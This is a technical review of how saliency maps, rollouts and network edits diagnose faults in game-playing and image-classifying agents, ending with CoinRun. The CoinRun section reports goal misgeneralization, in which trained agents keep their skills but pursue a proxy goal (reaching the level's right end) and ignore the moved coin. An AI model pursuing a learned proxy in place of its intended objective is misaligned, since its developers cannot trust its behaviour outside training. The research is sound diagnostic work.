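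For the first fault, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained classifier could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had learned to use the background. They compared its saliency maps with two reference maps, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The first reference map was based partly on how the method itself had scored the background without an animal, and the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. The second marked the whole background and none of the animal. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against that one, but two scored below 0.08. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identified the background cue, which is fair for most of them.

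Zhou and colleagues object that the animals may have mattered too. A classifier they trained on the same data was highly accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. The 97% figure therefore shows that the background was enough for the classifier, but not that it ignored the animals. A map that highlights a dog might be correct, and the reference map might be wrong to exclude it. The same uncertainty applies to the ball in the hint-pixel maps.

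For the second fault, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared an image's map from a model trained with the correct label to its map from a model trained with the wrong one. The two maps looked much the same for every method, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps could not reliably identify mislabeled images.

But these maps may have been faithful. A network can use the same ears and snout to classify a picture as a dog or, if it was trained on wrong labels, as a bird. Similarly, a game agent trained with the reward for cherries reversed might flee from them, yet the cherry could be as bright on its map as on the map of an agent that chases cherries. A saliency map shows where the relevant information is, so it's poorly suited to detecting a fault in how the model uses that information.

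### Does correcting the map correct the model?

If a saliency map correctly shows that a model relies on the wrong region, retraining the model until the map looks right seems a natural response. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tests whether image classifiers retrained this way do better on new data.

They used several methods to discourage a network from relying on anything outside a region marked as relevant. One, GradMask, penalises large gradients outside the region. Another, ActDiff, penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the full image and to the same image with the outside pixels shuffled. As a simpler comparison, they also trained networks only on the shuffled images.

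The first experiment used artificial images containing one or two crosses. A box in one corner indicated the correct answer during training, but its meaning was reversed in testing. Ordinary networks learned to use the box and got nearly every test image wrong. The correction methods moved the saliency away from the box and improved the results. But the networks trained on shuffled images also performed well, although their maps still highlighted the box.

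Viviano and colleagues then trained networks on real chest X-rays. One task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in training came from one of two image collections. The other was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients in training had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test data reversed both patterns. The table gives each network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (guessing gives 0.5). It also gives the overlap between the brightest part of a gradient map and the region marked as relevant, where 1 is a perfect match.

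| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

For the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the results, but the shuffled images gave the highest AUC without improving the maps. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its maps got slightly worse, and GradMask produced the best maps but did no better than guessing. Across all the trained networks, overlap and AUC were correlated for the artificial images but not for the X-rays.

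Viviano and colleagues now doubt that saliency maps can diagnose overfitting. They acknowledge that their samples were small, that training and testing differed greatly, and that a misleading cue may have been inside the marked region. Their results show that a better-looking map is weak evidence of a better model, so anyone who repairs an agent this way should test it again with the misleading cue changed. The results don't show that the maps were wrong, though, because overlap with a marked region measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

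### Planted cues in recent agents

An agent won't necessarily learn to use a planted cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents to answer factual and maths questions. The agents could search the web for the factual questions and run Python code for the maths questions. In some training runs, every factual question came with an irrelevant tag, such as one that looked like a reference to a web index. In others, every maths question came with a tag that looked like part of a computer program.

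To check for dependence on the tag, they asked the same questions with and without it. The web-index tag raised the rate of pointless searches on a set of simple maths problems from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy on these problems was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so the scores alone would hardly have revealed the habit. The programming tags had little effect on how often agents ran Python for factual questions. The largest increase on questions from the training source was 5.2 percentage points, and the same tag raised the rate by 4.1 points in agents that had never seen it in training.

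Yang and colleagues think this happened because the agents had learned to search well but had made little progress in maths, and an agent picks up a false cue only for a tool it has learned to use. The wording of the tag also mattered. When they put the programming tags on the factual questions, searches rose by at most 3.5 points, although the agents had learned that task well.

The experiment shows why the check matters, although it didn't involve saliency maps. If a researcher had planted the programming tags, skipped the check and found that a saliency map didn't highlight them, the researcher would have blamed the map for missing a cue that the agents hardly used.

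The closest recent work on game agents, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varies the training conditions but doesn't plant a cue that gives away the action. It compares agents trained with different rewards in a custom version of Pong. It also examines simulated people who can both see and sense their own body position, and reports that some overfitted to a redundant sense. Because saliency maps have no ground truth, the paper repeats its main results with several saliency methods. Agreement between methods is reassuring, but they can share a weakness, such as missing a saturated cue.

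### Can people tell where the fault lies?

Even a map that highlights the planted cue is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one trained with real hints and the other with random ones. The students watched the plain videos first and then the same videos with saliency maps. Each time, they said which agent had the more robust strategy:

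| | Can't tell | Agent with real hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students who chose the control agent, the intended answer, rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%). Those who switched generally explained that the other agent attended mostly to "the green dots". But all the students saw the maps second, and no separate group watched the plain videos twice, so some may have changed their minds just from taking a second look.

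With the maps, 21 students (67.7%) said that the first agent mainly used the hint pixels. At least three of them therefore identified the cue but still didn't choose the control agent. This task was also easier than judging a disputed frame, because the students could compare a faulty agent with a sound one side by side.

In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the classifier that relied on the background did not highlight what they expected, but some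 recommended it anyway.

Participants rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the predictions because they can often judge a dog's breed for themselves, and that they might rely more on the maps in an unfamiliar task. Relying on predictions also works only if the fault has already caused visible mistakes, and Greydanus and colleagues' agents with real hints played as well as the others.

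In a game, it can be harder to tell whether a choice is a mistake. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied 124 people with no background in AI who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. One group saw only the game. The other three groups also saw saliency maps, bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each choice, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing any explanation for it.

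Some of the agent's choices were counter-intuitive. It might attack neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, or attack an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friend. Every group predicted these choices less accurately than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. For one of these choices, 77% of the participants were wrong.

People who saw both maps and bars gave significantly better general descriptions of the agent at the end than those who saw neither. But they also had more to take in, and at three decisions they made the least accurate predictions of any group. Anderson and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether a surprising choice was a mistake. Still, people who can't anticipate a surprising choice after seeing several earlier explanations probably don't understand the agent well enough to judge whether the choice was wrong.

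The agent also had a fault that nobody had planted. It predicted large penalties for damaging its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked friends in random exploratory moves, and its value estimates still included the risk of such attacks after the random moves had stopped. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the reward bars. The fault was in the size of the predicted penalty, so a saliency map could at best have shown which objects the prediction depended on.

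### From planted faults to unknown ones

Suppose that, in tests with planted cues, a method highlights the cue in 90% of the agents that depend on it and in 10% of those that don't. A researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a new agent relies on a certain cue, but the map doesn't highlight it. If the same rates apply, the chance that the agent relies on the cue falls to 10%. If the method instead highlights this kind of cue in only 40% of the agents that depend on it, the chance falls only to 40%, so the missing highlight is weak evidence that the agent ignores the cue.

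The second case is quite possible, because researchers tend to plant cues that are easy to add and easy to recognise on a map. An unknown fault may be faint, spread out or missing from the screen, or it may carry the same information as a legitimate cue. The network and its training also matter. Greydanus and colleagues trained their hint-pixel agents to imitate an expert, and the same map might perform differently on agents that learned from reward. Results from image classifiers are even less directly relevant. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) argues that frameworks for evaluating feature attributions on fixed, labelled data don't apply directly to policies in changing environments.

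A saliency method's failures on planted faults probably generalize better than its successes. There is little reason to trust a method with a subtle cue if it misses a large, isolated one that the agent certainly uses, but a method that finds the large cue may still miss the subtle one.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers try their explanation method on models with known dependences before using it on the real one. This is most informative when the planted cue resembles the suspected fault. If a Pong agent is suspected of following the opponent's paddle, a researcher could train some agents with the ball hidden, so that they have to use the paddle, and others with the opponent hidden. After confirming what each group depends on, the researcher could draw saliency maps for both groups on ordinary frames. If the paddle is about equally bright for both, its brightness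 on the suspect agent's map is not evidence that the agent follows it.

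## Was the chosen action a mistake?

A researcher can test the decision without a saliency map by restoring the game to the moment of the choice and trying each action. The agent's own value estimates can't replace this test. If the agent goes left because it overestimates the return from going left, the same estimates will make left look like the best move.

### Regret and advantage

Let Q(s, a) be the average return that follows when the agent takes action a in state s and then plays on in some fixed way. A network's own Q-values are only estimates of it. The regret of an action is how much worse it is than the best action available:

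regret(s, a) = (highest Q(s, b) over all actions b) − Q(s, a)

The advantage compares the action with what the agent does on average. If π(b) is the policy's probability of action b, then:

V(s) = Σ π(b) × Q(s, b), and advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Take the maze agent that goes left 57% of the time, goes right 35% and stays 8%. Suppose the three actions lead to average returns of 6, 8 and 1, which makes V about 6.3:

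| Action | Average return | Advantage | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | −0.3 | 2 |
| Right | 8 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Stay | 1 | −5.3 | 7 |

Going left is a mistake that loses 2 points. The advantage is less useful for finding mistakes because it depends on how well the agent usually plays. If the same agent stayed put 90% of the time and split the rest evenly, V would fall to 1.6 and left would have an advantage of 4.4, even though right would still be better by 2.

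### Forcing each action from the same state

Researchers usually measure Q(s, a) with rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game. *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) describes rollouts that start in state s, take action a, and then follow the policy for a set number of steps. The estimate is the average return over K rollouts. The researcher then repeats this from the same state for every other action. Since only the first action differs, a reliable difference between the averages must come from that action.

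Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Move?*, used forced actions to train models that play browser games from screenshots. They note that a game's final score is a poor measure of a single move, because later play can undo a good move or make up for a bad one. They therefore added a way to save and restore each training game. From each saved state, they forced every action in turn and let a frozen copy of the model continue, for ten decisions in all. They did this four times per action and averaged the gain in score.

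Training on 1,024 such states from the number puzzle 2048 raised the models' average progress on 170 tasks in 34 games by 13.0 to 29.2 percentage points, depending on model size. This suggests that even short, noisy rollouts contain useful information about which moves are good. But part of the gain may have come from learning to give valid answers, since invalid ones earned no reward.

The rollouts have to run long enough for the action's consequences to appear. In Pong, where points are rare, a ten-step rollout would usually end before either side scored, and every action would look equally good.

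The saved state must also be complete, including the agent's memory if the agent has a recurrent layer. Some simulators contain hidden variables that a researcher must fill in before starting a rollout. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) compares two ways of selecting a method for filling them in, and finds that one of the two can work poorly with the most natural rollout procedure.

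Restoring the hidden variables exactly can make a reasonable action look like a mistake. Suppose a ghost waits behind one of two closed doors and the agent's observations don't reveal which. If every rollout puts the ghost behind the left door, going left looks like a mistake only because the rollouts use information the agent lacked. To judge the decision by the information the agent had, the researcher should vary the ghost's position across rollouts in line with the agent's observations up to that point.

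### How many rollouts are enough

If the game and the policy are both deterministic, one rollout per action gives the exact answer. Otherwise the returns vary from one rollout to the next. If they have a standard deviation of σ, and each action gets K independent rollouts, the difference between two averages has a standard error of:

σ × √(2 / K)

A true difference d equals two standard errors when K, the number of rollouts per action, is 8σ² / d². If the standard deviation σ is 10 points and d is 2 points, K is 200. The measured difference would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. With 400 rollouts per action, that would happen about one time in five. With only four, the standard error would be 7.1 points, more than three times the true difference.

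Using the same random numbers for each action can help, because luck then tends to affect the actions alike. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.8, 40 rollouts per action are as informative as 200 unpaired ones.

Estimated regret also tends to be too high, because the researcher compares the chosen action with whichever action has the highest average. Suppose six actions are equally good, the standard deviation is 10, and each action gets four rollouts. The highest of the six averages will be about 6.3 points too high on average, and a faultless action will appear to have that much regret. The researcher can avoid this by using one batch of rollouts to pick the strongest rival and a fresh batch to compare it with the chosen action.

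Yang and colleagues rescaled their results so that the best action in each state scored 1 and the worst scored 0, even if the difference between them was due to chance. When judging a single frame, this could make noise look like a clear mistake. It may do little harm in training, where errors can average out over a thousand states.

### Whose later play?

Regret depends on which policy chooses the actions after the forced one. *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) calls an action "good" if it has the highest value under a fixed policy and "bad" if its value is lower. If the fixed policy is the agent's own, this definition identifies mistakes given how the agent will continue, which may differ from mistakes given optimal play.

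Suppose a platform game offers an upper route with a difficult jump and a lower route without one. A perfect player would average 10 points on the upper route and 6 on the lower. The agent usually misses the jump, so it averages 2 on the upper route and 5 on the lower. When it takes the lower route, its regret is 0 relative to its own later play and 4 relative to perfect play. The agent chose the right route for its ability, but it needs to get better at jumping.

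Conversely, an action can do real damage without lowering the chance of success for the particular agent that took it. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) studies agents that repair faulty computer networks. It estimates the value of a state by resuming the agent there four times and counting how often it repairs the network. It also scores each action independently of the agent's later behaviour. All 19 actions that scored −2 or lower had an estimated advantage of zero in the rollouts. By the time an action changed how far the network was from repair, this agent's success or failure was already nearly settled. Four continuations would also miss a small drop in the success rate, because they can only give rates of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

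An action with no regret relative to the agent's own play may still be a poor one. Ideally a researcher would also report regret relative to optimal play, but optimal play is usually unknown outside games small enough for a computer to search completely. In an Atari game, a stronger agent could take over after the forced action, which would give a standard between the agent's own play and optimal play.

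### Good actions that depend on a fragile cue

An agent that copies hint pixels, or follows the opponent's paddle in Pong, might have zero regret in every frame of the ordinary game. Its weakness shows up only when the game is altered so that the cue no longer indicates the right move. Regret then has an advantage over the game score, because a lower score may only mean that the altered game is harder, whereas higher regret means that the agent passed up better actions.

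*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from Breakout, though it measures scores rather than regret. It compares ten agents for each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the range of possible returns as well as the average. It tracks what share of the saliency falls on the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score.

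Early in training, saliency shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle for all four algorithms, before the agents' scores noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of saliency rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO. DQN levelled off at about 200 points, while the other three reached about 400.

The experimenters then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their points at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any agent, so unfamiliar colours alone don't explain the failures. QR-DQN is the most instructive case because you couldn't tell from its score in the ordinary game that it was more fragile than A2C or PPO.

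The order of events in training is weaker evidence. Saliency moved to the ball before scores rose, which fits the idea that an agent must learn to use the ball before it can play well, but many other things in the network were changing at the same time. A further experiment changed one possible cause directly. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a stored collection of past moves, and the experimenters varied its size from 100 moves to a million. Larger collections raised the bricks' share of saliency from about 25% to about 60%. Among DQN agents that performed similarly, those with smaller collections coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each average covers only three agents.

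The paper also connects saliency to particular choices. In one version of its custom Pong game, a second ball is worth nothing. In 100 trials, each of 20 agents trained on this version could reach either ball but not both. They mostly went for the ball worth points, which also had more saliency, but sometimes played the worthless one. Under the game's scoring, playing the worthless ball is a mistake because it earns nothing and lets the other ball past.

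The evidence is less direct for the simulated people who supposedly overfitted to their sense of body position, a redundant input. They trained with buttons in fixed positions and had less saliency on the buttons than agents that trained with moving ones. But remembering where the buttons are is a good strategy when they don't move. Moving the buttons after training would show how fragile that strategy is.

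### Three agents that played badly

Greydanus and colleagues also used saliency maps on agents that never reached human-level scores. The scores alone showed that the policies were poor, and the maps were meant to explain why.

- In Ms. Pacman, where the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase, several partly trained agents did not track the ghosts or even Pacman herself. They seemed to track the corridors, which change appearance as she eats the dots, as a substitute for her position.
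- In Frostbite, the player leaps between platforms. The map was bright over the goal at the top of the screen instead of the platform the agent was about to jump to.
- In Enduro, the map was bright over the distant mountains and not over a nearby car that the agent needed to avoid. Greydanus and colleagues presume that the agent used the mountains to navigate.

Highlighting the goal or the mountains isn't a fault in itself. If the mountains help the agent follow the road, a good driver might use them too. Failing to react to the car would be a fault, but a map that is dark over the car is only indirect evidence of it. The agent could still be reacting to the car, for instance if the car's effect is saturated.

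Greydanus and colleagues suggested that the Ms. Pacman agent may never have learned that ghosts were bad, because it received a reward of zero when one caught it. This is plausible, but capture still reduces the agent's total reward, because losing lives ends the game sooner and the agent misses the remaining dots. That loss may have been too far in the future to affect what the agent learned. In training, each step of delay reduced the weight of a reward by 1%, so dots the agent would have eaten 500 steps later counted for less than 1% of their value.

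They report no experiment that tests this explanation. The most direct test would be to train two groups of agents in the same way, except that agents in one group lose points whenever a ghost catches them. Each group should include several agents, because training runs vary. The researcher would place a ghost in the corridor ahead of each agent and record how often the agent turned away. If only the penalised agents learned to avoid ghosts, the missing penalty would be a convincing cause. If neither group did, the problem would lie elsewhere, perhaps in how the network processes the image. The researcher should also record ordinary points, since an agent facing a large penalty might learn to hide in a corner and eat nothing.

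The same ghost test on the original agents would check whether they ignored ghosts, as the map suggests. Rollouts could help find when an agent made its mistake. If every direction available in the last frame before a ghost strikes leads to capture, the action in that frame has no regret, and the mistake came earlier.

### Misreading the scene or choosing badly

If the original Ms. Pacman agents did make the wrong turn, there are two possible reasons. An agent might misread the scene, for instance by failing to locate the ghost, or it might locate the ghost and still choose a bad direction. A penalty for capture could fix the choice of direction, but it wouldn't help an agent whose network can't locate ghosts in the image.

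Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tried to separate these two kinds of failure. They tested language-based decision models rather than game agents that see a screen, and used factual questions rather than saliency maps. Most of the models were fast and picked an action from a list without writing out their reasoning. For comparison, the study also included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before answering.

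The main comparison used 19,663 states, most of them from text-based simulations such as household tasks and cooking games, and others from areas such as customer service and coding. For each state, the models chose the next action and also answered factual questions, such as what the agent was holding or whether its last action had succeeded. They answered each question separately, without seeing the other questions or answers. The table shows the percentage of states with each result for three of the systems:

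| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV (commercial fast system) | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B (open language model) | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

For the six most accurate models, 73 to 85% of wrong actions occurred in states where the model had answered every factual question correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that when strong models act wrongly, they have usually read the state correctly.

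That range is less striking given that the same six systems answered all the questions correctly in 83 to 94% of the states. Most of their errors would fall in those states even if misreading had no effect on the choice of action. Misreading was still associated with more errors. JEV chose wrongly in 21% of the states where it had all the facts right and in 38% of those where it had at least one wrong. The safer conclusion is that misreading is too rare in these systems to account for most of their errors.

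In the three main simulators, Li and colleagues measured regret by exact lookahead, counting how many steps each action marked wrong added to the shortest remaining plan. Between 5% and 42% of these supposed errors were optimal, depending on the system and the simulator. For GPT-6.1 Sol in the cooking games, 96% of the supposed errors that followed correct answers were optimal. Scoring actions against an answer key can therefore make a good model look as if it chooses badly, which is one more reason to measure what an action leads to.

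### When the questions are enough

When an agent answers questions about a frame correctly but then takes a wrong action, this points to a bad choice only if the questions covered the facts needed to make that choice. Suppose the questions about a Ms. Pacman frame cover where the ghost and walls are, but not whether the ghost is edible. An agent could answer them all correctly and still run from a ghost it should chase, because it failed to recognize that the ghost was edible.

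Li and colleagues turn this into a condition that a researcher can check without running the model. They group states that share the same correct answers to the questions, with the goal, the rules and the remaining context held fixed. The questions are sufficient if at least one action is correct in every state in the group. Otherwise the answers don't determine what to do, and the error can't be blamed on the decision alone.

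Comparing the states two at a time isn't enough. Suppose the correct actions are left or right in one state, right or stay in another, and left or stay in a third. Every pair of states shares a correct action, but no action is correct in all three.

The questions about the 19,663 states don't generally meet this condition, so the 73 to 85% includes both bad choices and cases where the questions missed a relevant fact. Li and colleagues therefore generated 1,200 further states in which the questions were sufficient by design. Each state had four ordered rules and a default action, and the model had to apply the first rule whose condition held. JEV answered the questions about those conditions almost perfectly, and when given only a list of the facts, it always chose the right action. When it had to work from the full history of events, it chose the right action 79% of the time. Adding its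 own earlier answers to the history raised this to 97%, which is good evidence that JEV had read the facts but failed to combine them.

GPT-6.1 Sol showed the opposite pattern. It made 86 errors on the generated states, and it had answered all four relevant questions correctly in only 26 of those cases. On the ordinary states, 85% of its errors followed correct answers. The two sets of states differ in other ways too, but the contrast shows that it is risky to infer that a model chose badly from questions that may be incomplete.

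Li and colleagues acknowledge that even correct answers to sufficient questions show only that the model can extract facts when asked, not that it used them when it chose the action.

### Why a saliency map cannot separate the two

Suppose two Ms. Pacman agents both turn left into a ghost. One has learned to flee from ghosts, but its network confuses left and right, so it responds as if the ghost were on the right. The other locates the ghost correctly but has learned to approach ghosts. For both agents, the action margin for left is 2 with the ghost on the screen and −1 without it, so a saliency map of that margin would be equally bright over the ghost. The map would correctly show that the ghost determined the move, but not whether the agent misread the ghost's position or chose badly despite locating it correctly.

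Moving the ghost to the right wouldn't distinguish them either, because both agents would then turn right. The researcher needs a situation in which the two agents would move differently. Making the ghost edible would work if the confused agent has also learned to chase edible ghosts. The confused agent would then run away from the ghost, while the other agent would still approach it.

A dark ghost on the map is just as ambiguous. The network may not detect the ghost, or it may detect it but give it no weight when choosing an action. A researcher can train a small classifier to predict the ghost's position from the activity inside the Atari agent's network. If the classifier fails on new frames, it is more likely that the network doesn't detect the ghost. If it succeeds, the network contains information about the ghost's position, but the policy may not use it.

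## CoinRun: an agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies, spinning saws and pits of lava. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level at random but always puts the coin at the far right. Because the layout varies, an agent can't win by repeating a fixed series of moves, the way some Pong agents do.

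One team mapped the objects that affect a CoinRun agent's predictions, then edited the network to test the maps. On ordinary levels, the map marked the coin as a positive sign. But when another team moved the coin, agents ran past it.

### Attribution in a hidden layer

In 2020, a team led by Jacob Hilton trained a CoinRun agent for about two billion steps. Its network has no memory and computes nine logits and a value estimate from a single 64×64 colour image. Since the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is roughly the agent's predicted chance of finishing the level, reduced slightly for each step of delay.

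Most of the maps described so far score pixels or patches of the screen. Hilton's team instead scored the activity of a hidden layer, the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where they found signs that the network was recognising objects. The layer covers the screen with a grid and holds 32 numbers, one per "channel", at each position. They made their maps in five steps:

1. Run the network on a frame and record the layer's activity, *a*. The rest of the network turns this activity into the value estimate, so V = F(a).
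2. Score every number in the layer with Integrated Gradients, following a path from zero activity to *a* instead of from a black image to the real one.
3. Do this for a few thousand frames. Then use non-negative matrix factorisation, which summarises a large table of numbers by a few recurring patterns, to combine the 32 channels into a handful of "directions".
4. Find the image patches that activate each direction most strongly, and name the direction after what they show, such as "coin" or "enemy moving left".
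5. Give each direction a colour and draw its attributions over the frame.

As a formula, the second step is:

attribution = a × ∫₀¹ F′(αa) dα

Hilton's team approximated the integral in ten steps, so the attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), apart from a small error. The finished map shows which kind of object the network responded to and whether that response raised the predicted chance of success (a positive attribution) or lowered it (a negative one).

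The same method can explain an action's logit, but Hilton's team focused on the value estimate, so their pictures are mainly evidence about what the agent predicts.

Some attributions had an unexpected sign. In one frame, the direction for saws had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. The team's best guess was that when two things usually appear together, training doesn't determine how the network divides the credit between them. Their example was the coin and the long wall, which both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate would be the same on every ordinary level. A positive attribution for the coin is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do when the coin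 and the wall are apart.

### Failed levels and "hallucinations"

The trained agent failed fewer than 1 in 100 levels. Hilton's team went through some of the failures step by step and described three as examples. In the first, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far right and hit the saw. In the second, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, but this made it step off a box onto an enemy. In the third, the agent's target platform moved below the edge of the screen, and the agent fell short.

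The first and third failures would be easy to misjudge from a map because the saw was not in the image, and a network without memory can use only the current image. The map would be dark where the saw had been, and a viewer who remembered the saw from the previous frame might think the map had missed it. The remedy is memory or a wider view. The team also noticed that bad luck often contributed, because the agent samples its actions.

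They looked for errors in the value estimate too, by searching for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the agent had predicted. This led to two cases that they call hallucinations, in which the network responded to an object that wasn't there:

- The value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the network responded to it as a coin.
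- The estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step. The agent's own figure, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the direction for saws.

Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did. The map may have been accurate and the value estimate wrong, though a viewer who saw "coin" marked on a patch of background would probably blame the map. The sudden jump in the estimate suggests that the map was accurate, but the evidence would be stronger if the team had also painted over the yellow-brown shape and seen the estimate drop back. The saw example is less certain, because a real saw was also on the screen and most directions in that frame had large attributions of both signs, which the team could not fully explain.

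### Blinding the agent to one object

To test their maps, Hilton's team edited the network so that it could no longer use a chosen direction. If *v* is the direction for saws, the edit removes the part of the layer's activity that lies along *v*:

a′ = a − v × (v · a) / (v · v)

They built this subtraction into the weights of the next layer. Most directions consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

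They made one edited network for saws and another for enemies moving left, then ran each on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, according to what it hit:

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

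Removing the saw direction made deaths by saw about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. This supports the attribution much better than a plausible picture does, because the result could easily have been different. If the direction had represented the edges of platforms, the agent would have had other kinds of accidents. If the policy didn't use the direction, nothing would have changed. If the edit had damaged the network in general, all the failures should have become more common. The test also connects the agent's value estimates to its behaviour, because the team found the directions by explaining those estimates, and removing one changed how the agent played.

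The second edit had a less clear result. The number of levels in which an enemy moving right killed the agent rose from 12 to 97, although the team reports no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. They point out that enemies can turn around, so the agent may have failed to avoid an enemy moving left and hit it after it turned. This explanation is reasonable, but it can't be confirmed from the table.

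Neither edit made the agent completely blind. When the team made the saws invisible in the game, the original network died on saws in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited network did with visible saws. The edited network must have had another way to detect saws that the map didn't identify. So the edit showed that the highlighted direction mattered, but not that the network relied on it alone.

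The published edits blinded the agent to hazards but not to the coin. Blinding it to coins would have helped show whether it relies on them, even on ordinary levels, because an agent that needs to see the coin should get lost near the end, while one that just runs right should finish as usual.

### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then put the coin at a random, reachable place to test what goal the agents had learned. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end, sometimes running into the coin by accident.

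Koch and colleagues distinguish this from the more familiar failure in which an agent in a new environment stops doing anything useful. The CoinRun agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what it was trained for. They first called this an objective robustness failure, then renamed it "goal misgeneralization" in a revised version of the paper. They use "goal" to mean whatever description best predicts the agent's behaviour, and they don't assume that the network explicitly represents one.

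Two of the researchers also described the work in a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Koch's username). In a footnote, they report running the published agent from Hilton's team on the altered levels. Like their own agents, it ran past the coin unless it happened to hit it. The result therefore applies to the agent whose maps had marked the coin as good news.

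In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the usual way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, and a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards and not getting stuck. The agent's score alone would have been misleading, because it suggests the agent was at least partly trying to collect the coin. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it.

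That example is imperfect evidence. The game keeps the agent in the centre of the screen, so in ordinary training the network never sees a coin in the left half of the image, behind the agent. Levels where the agent passes a coin that was in front of it are better evidence. A stricter test would use pairs of levels that are identical except that the coin is on an upper route in one and a lower route in the other. If the agent took the same route in both, the coin's position would not have influenced its choice.

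A low score for the intended goal can also mean that the agent is lost. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore scores the suspected goal separately. In one of its games, a mouse learns to find cheese that is in a corner of the maze during training. The experimenters counted how often the mouse reached the cheese and how often it reached the corner on 256 levels chosen to separate the two goals. One score rose as the other fell, which suggests that the mice that missed the cheese could still navigate and were heading for the corner.

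The CoinRun agent's policy is at fault on both ordinary and altered levels, although only the altered levels expose the fault. On ordinary levels, running right leads to the coin, and the agent's regret is probably close to zero. On altered levels, the agent passes up a reward that it could reach. Calling this a fault may seem unfair, because nothing in training distinguished the coin from the end of the level. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the ambiguity is what makes the problem hard.

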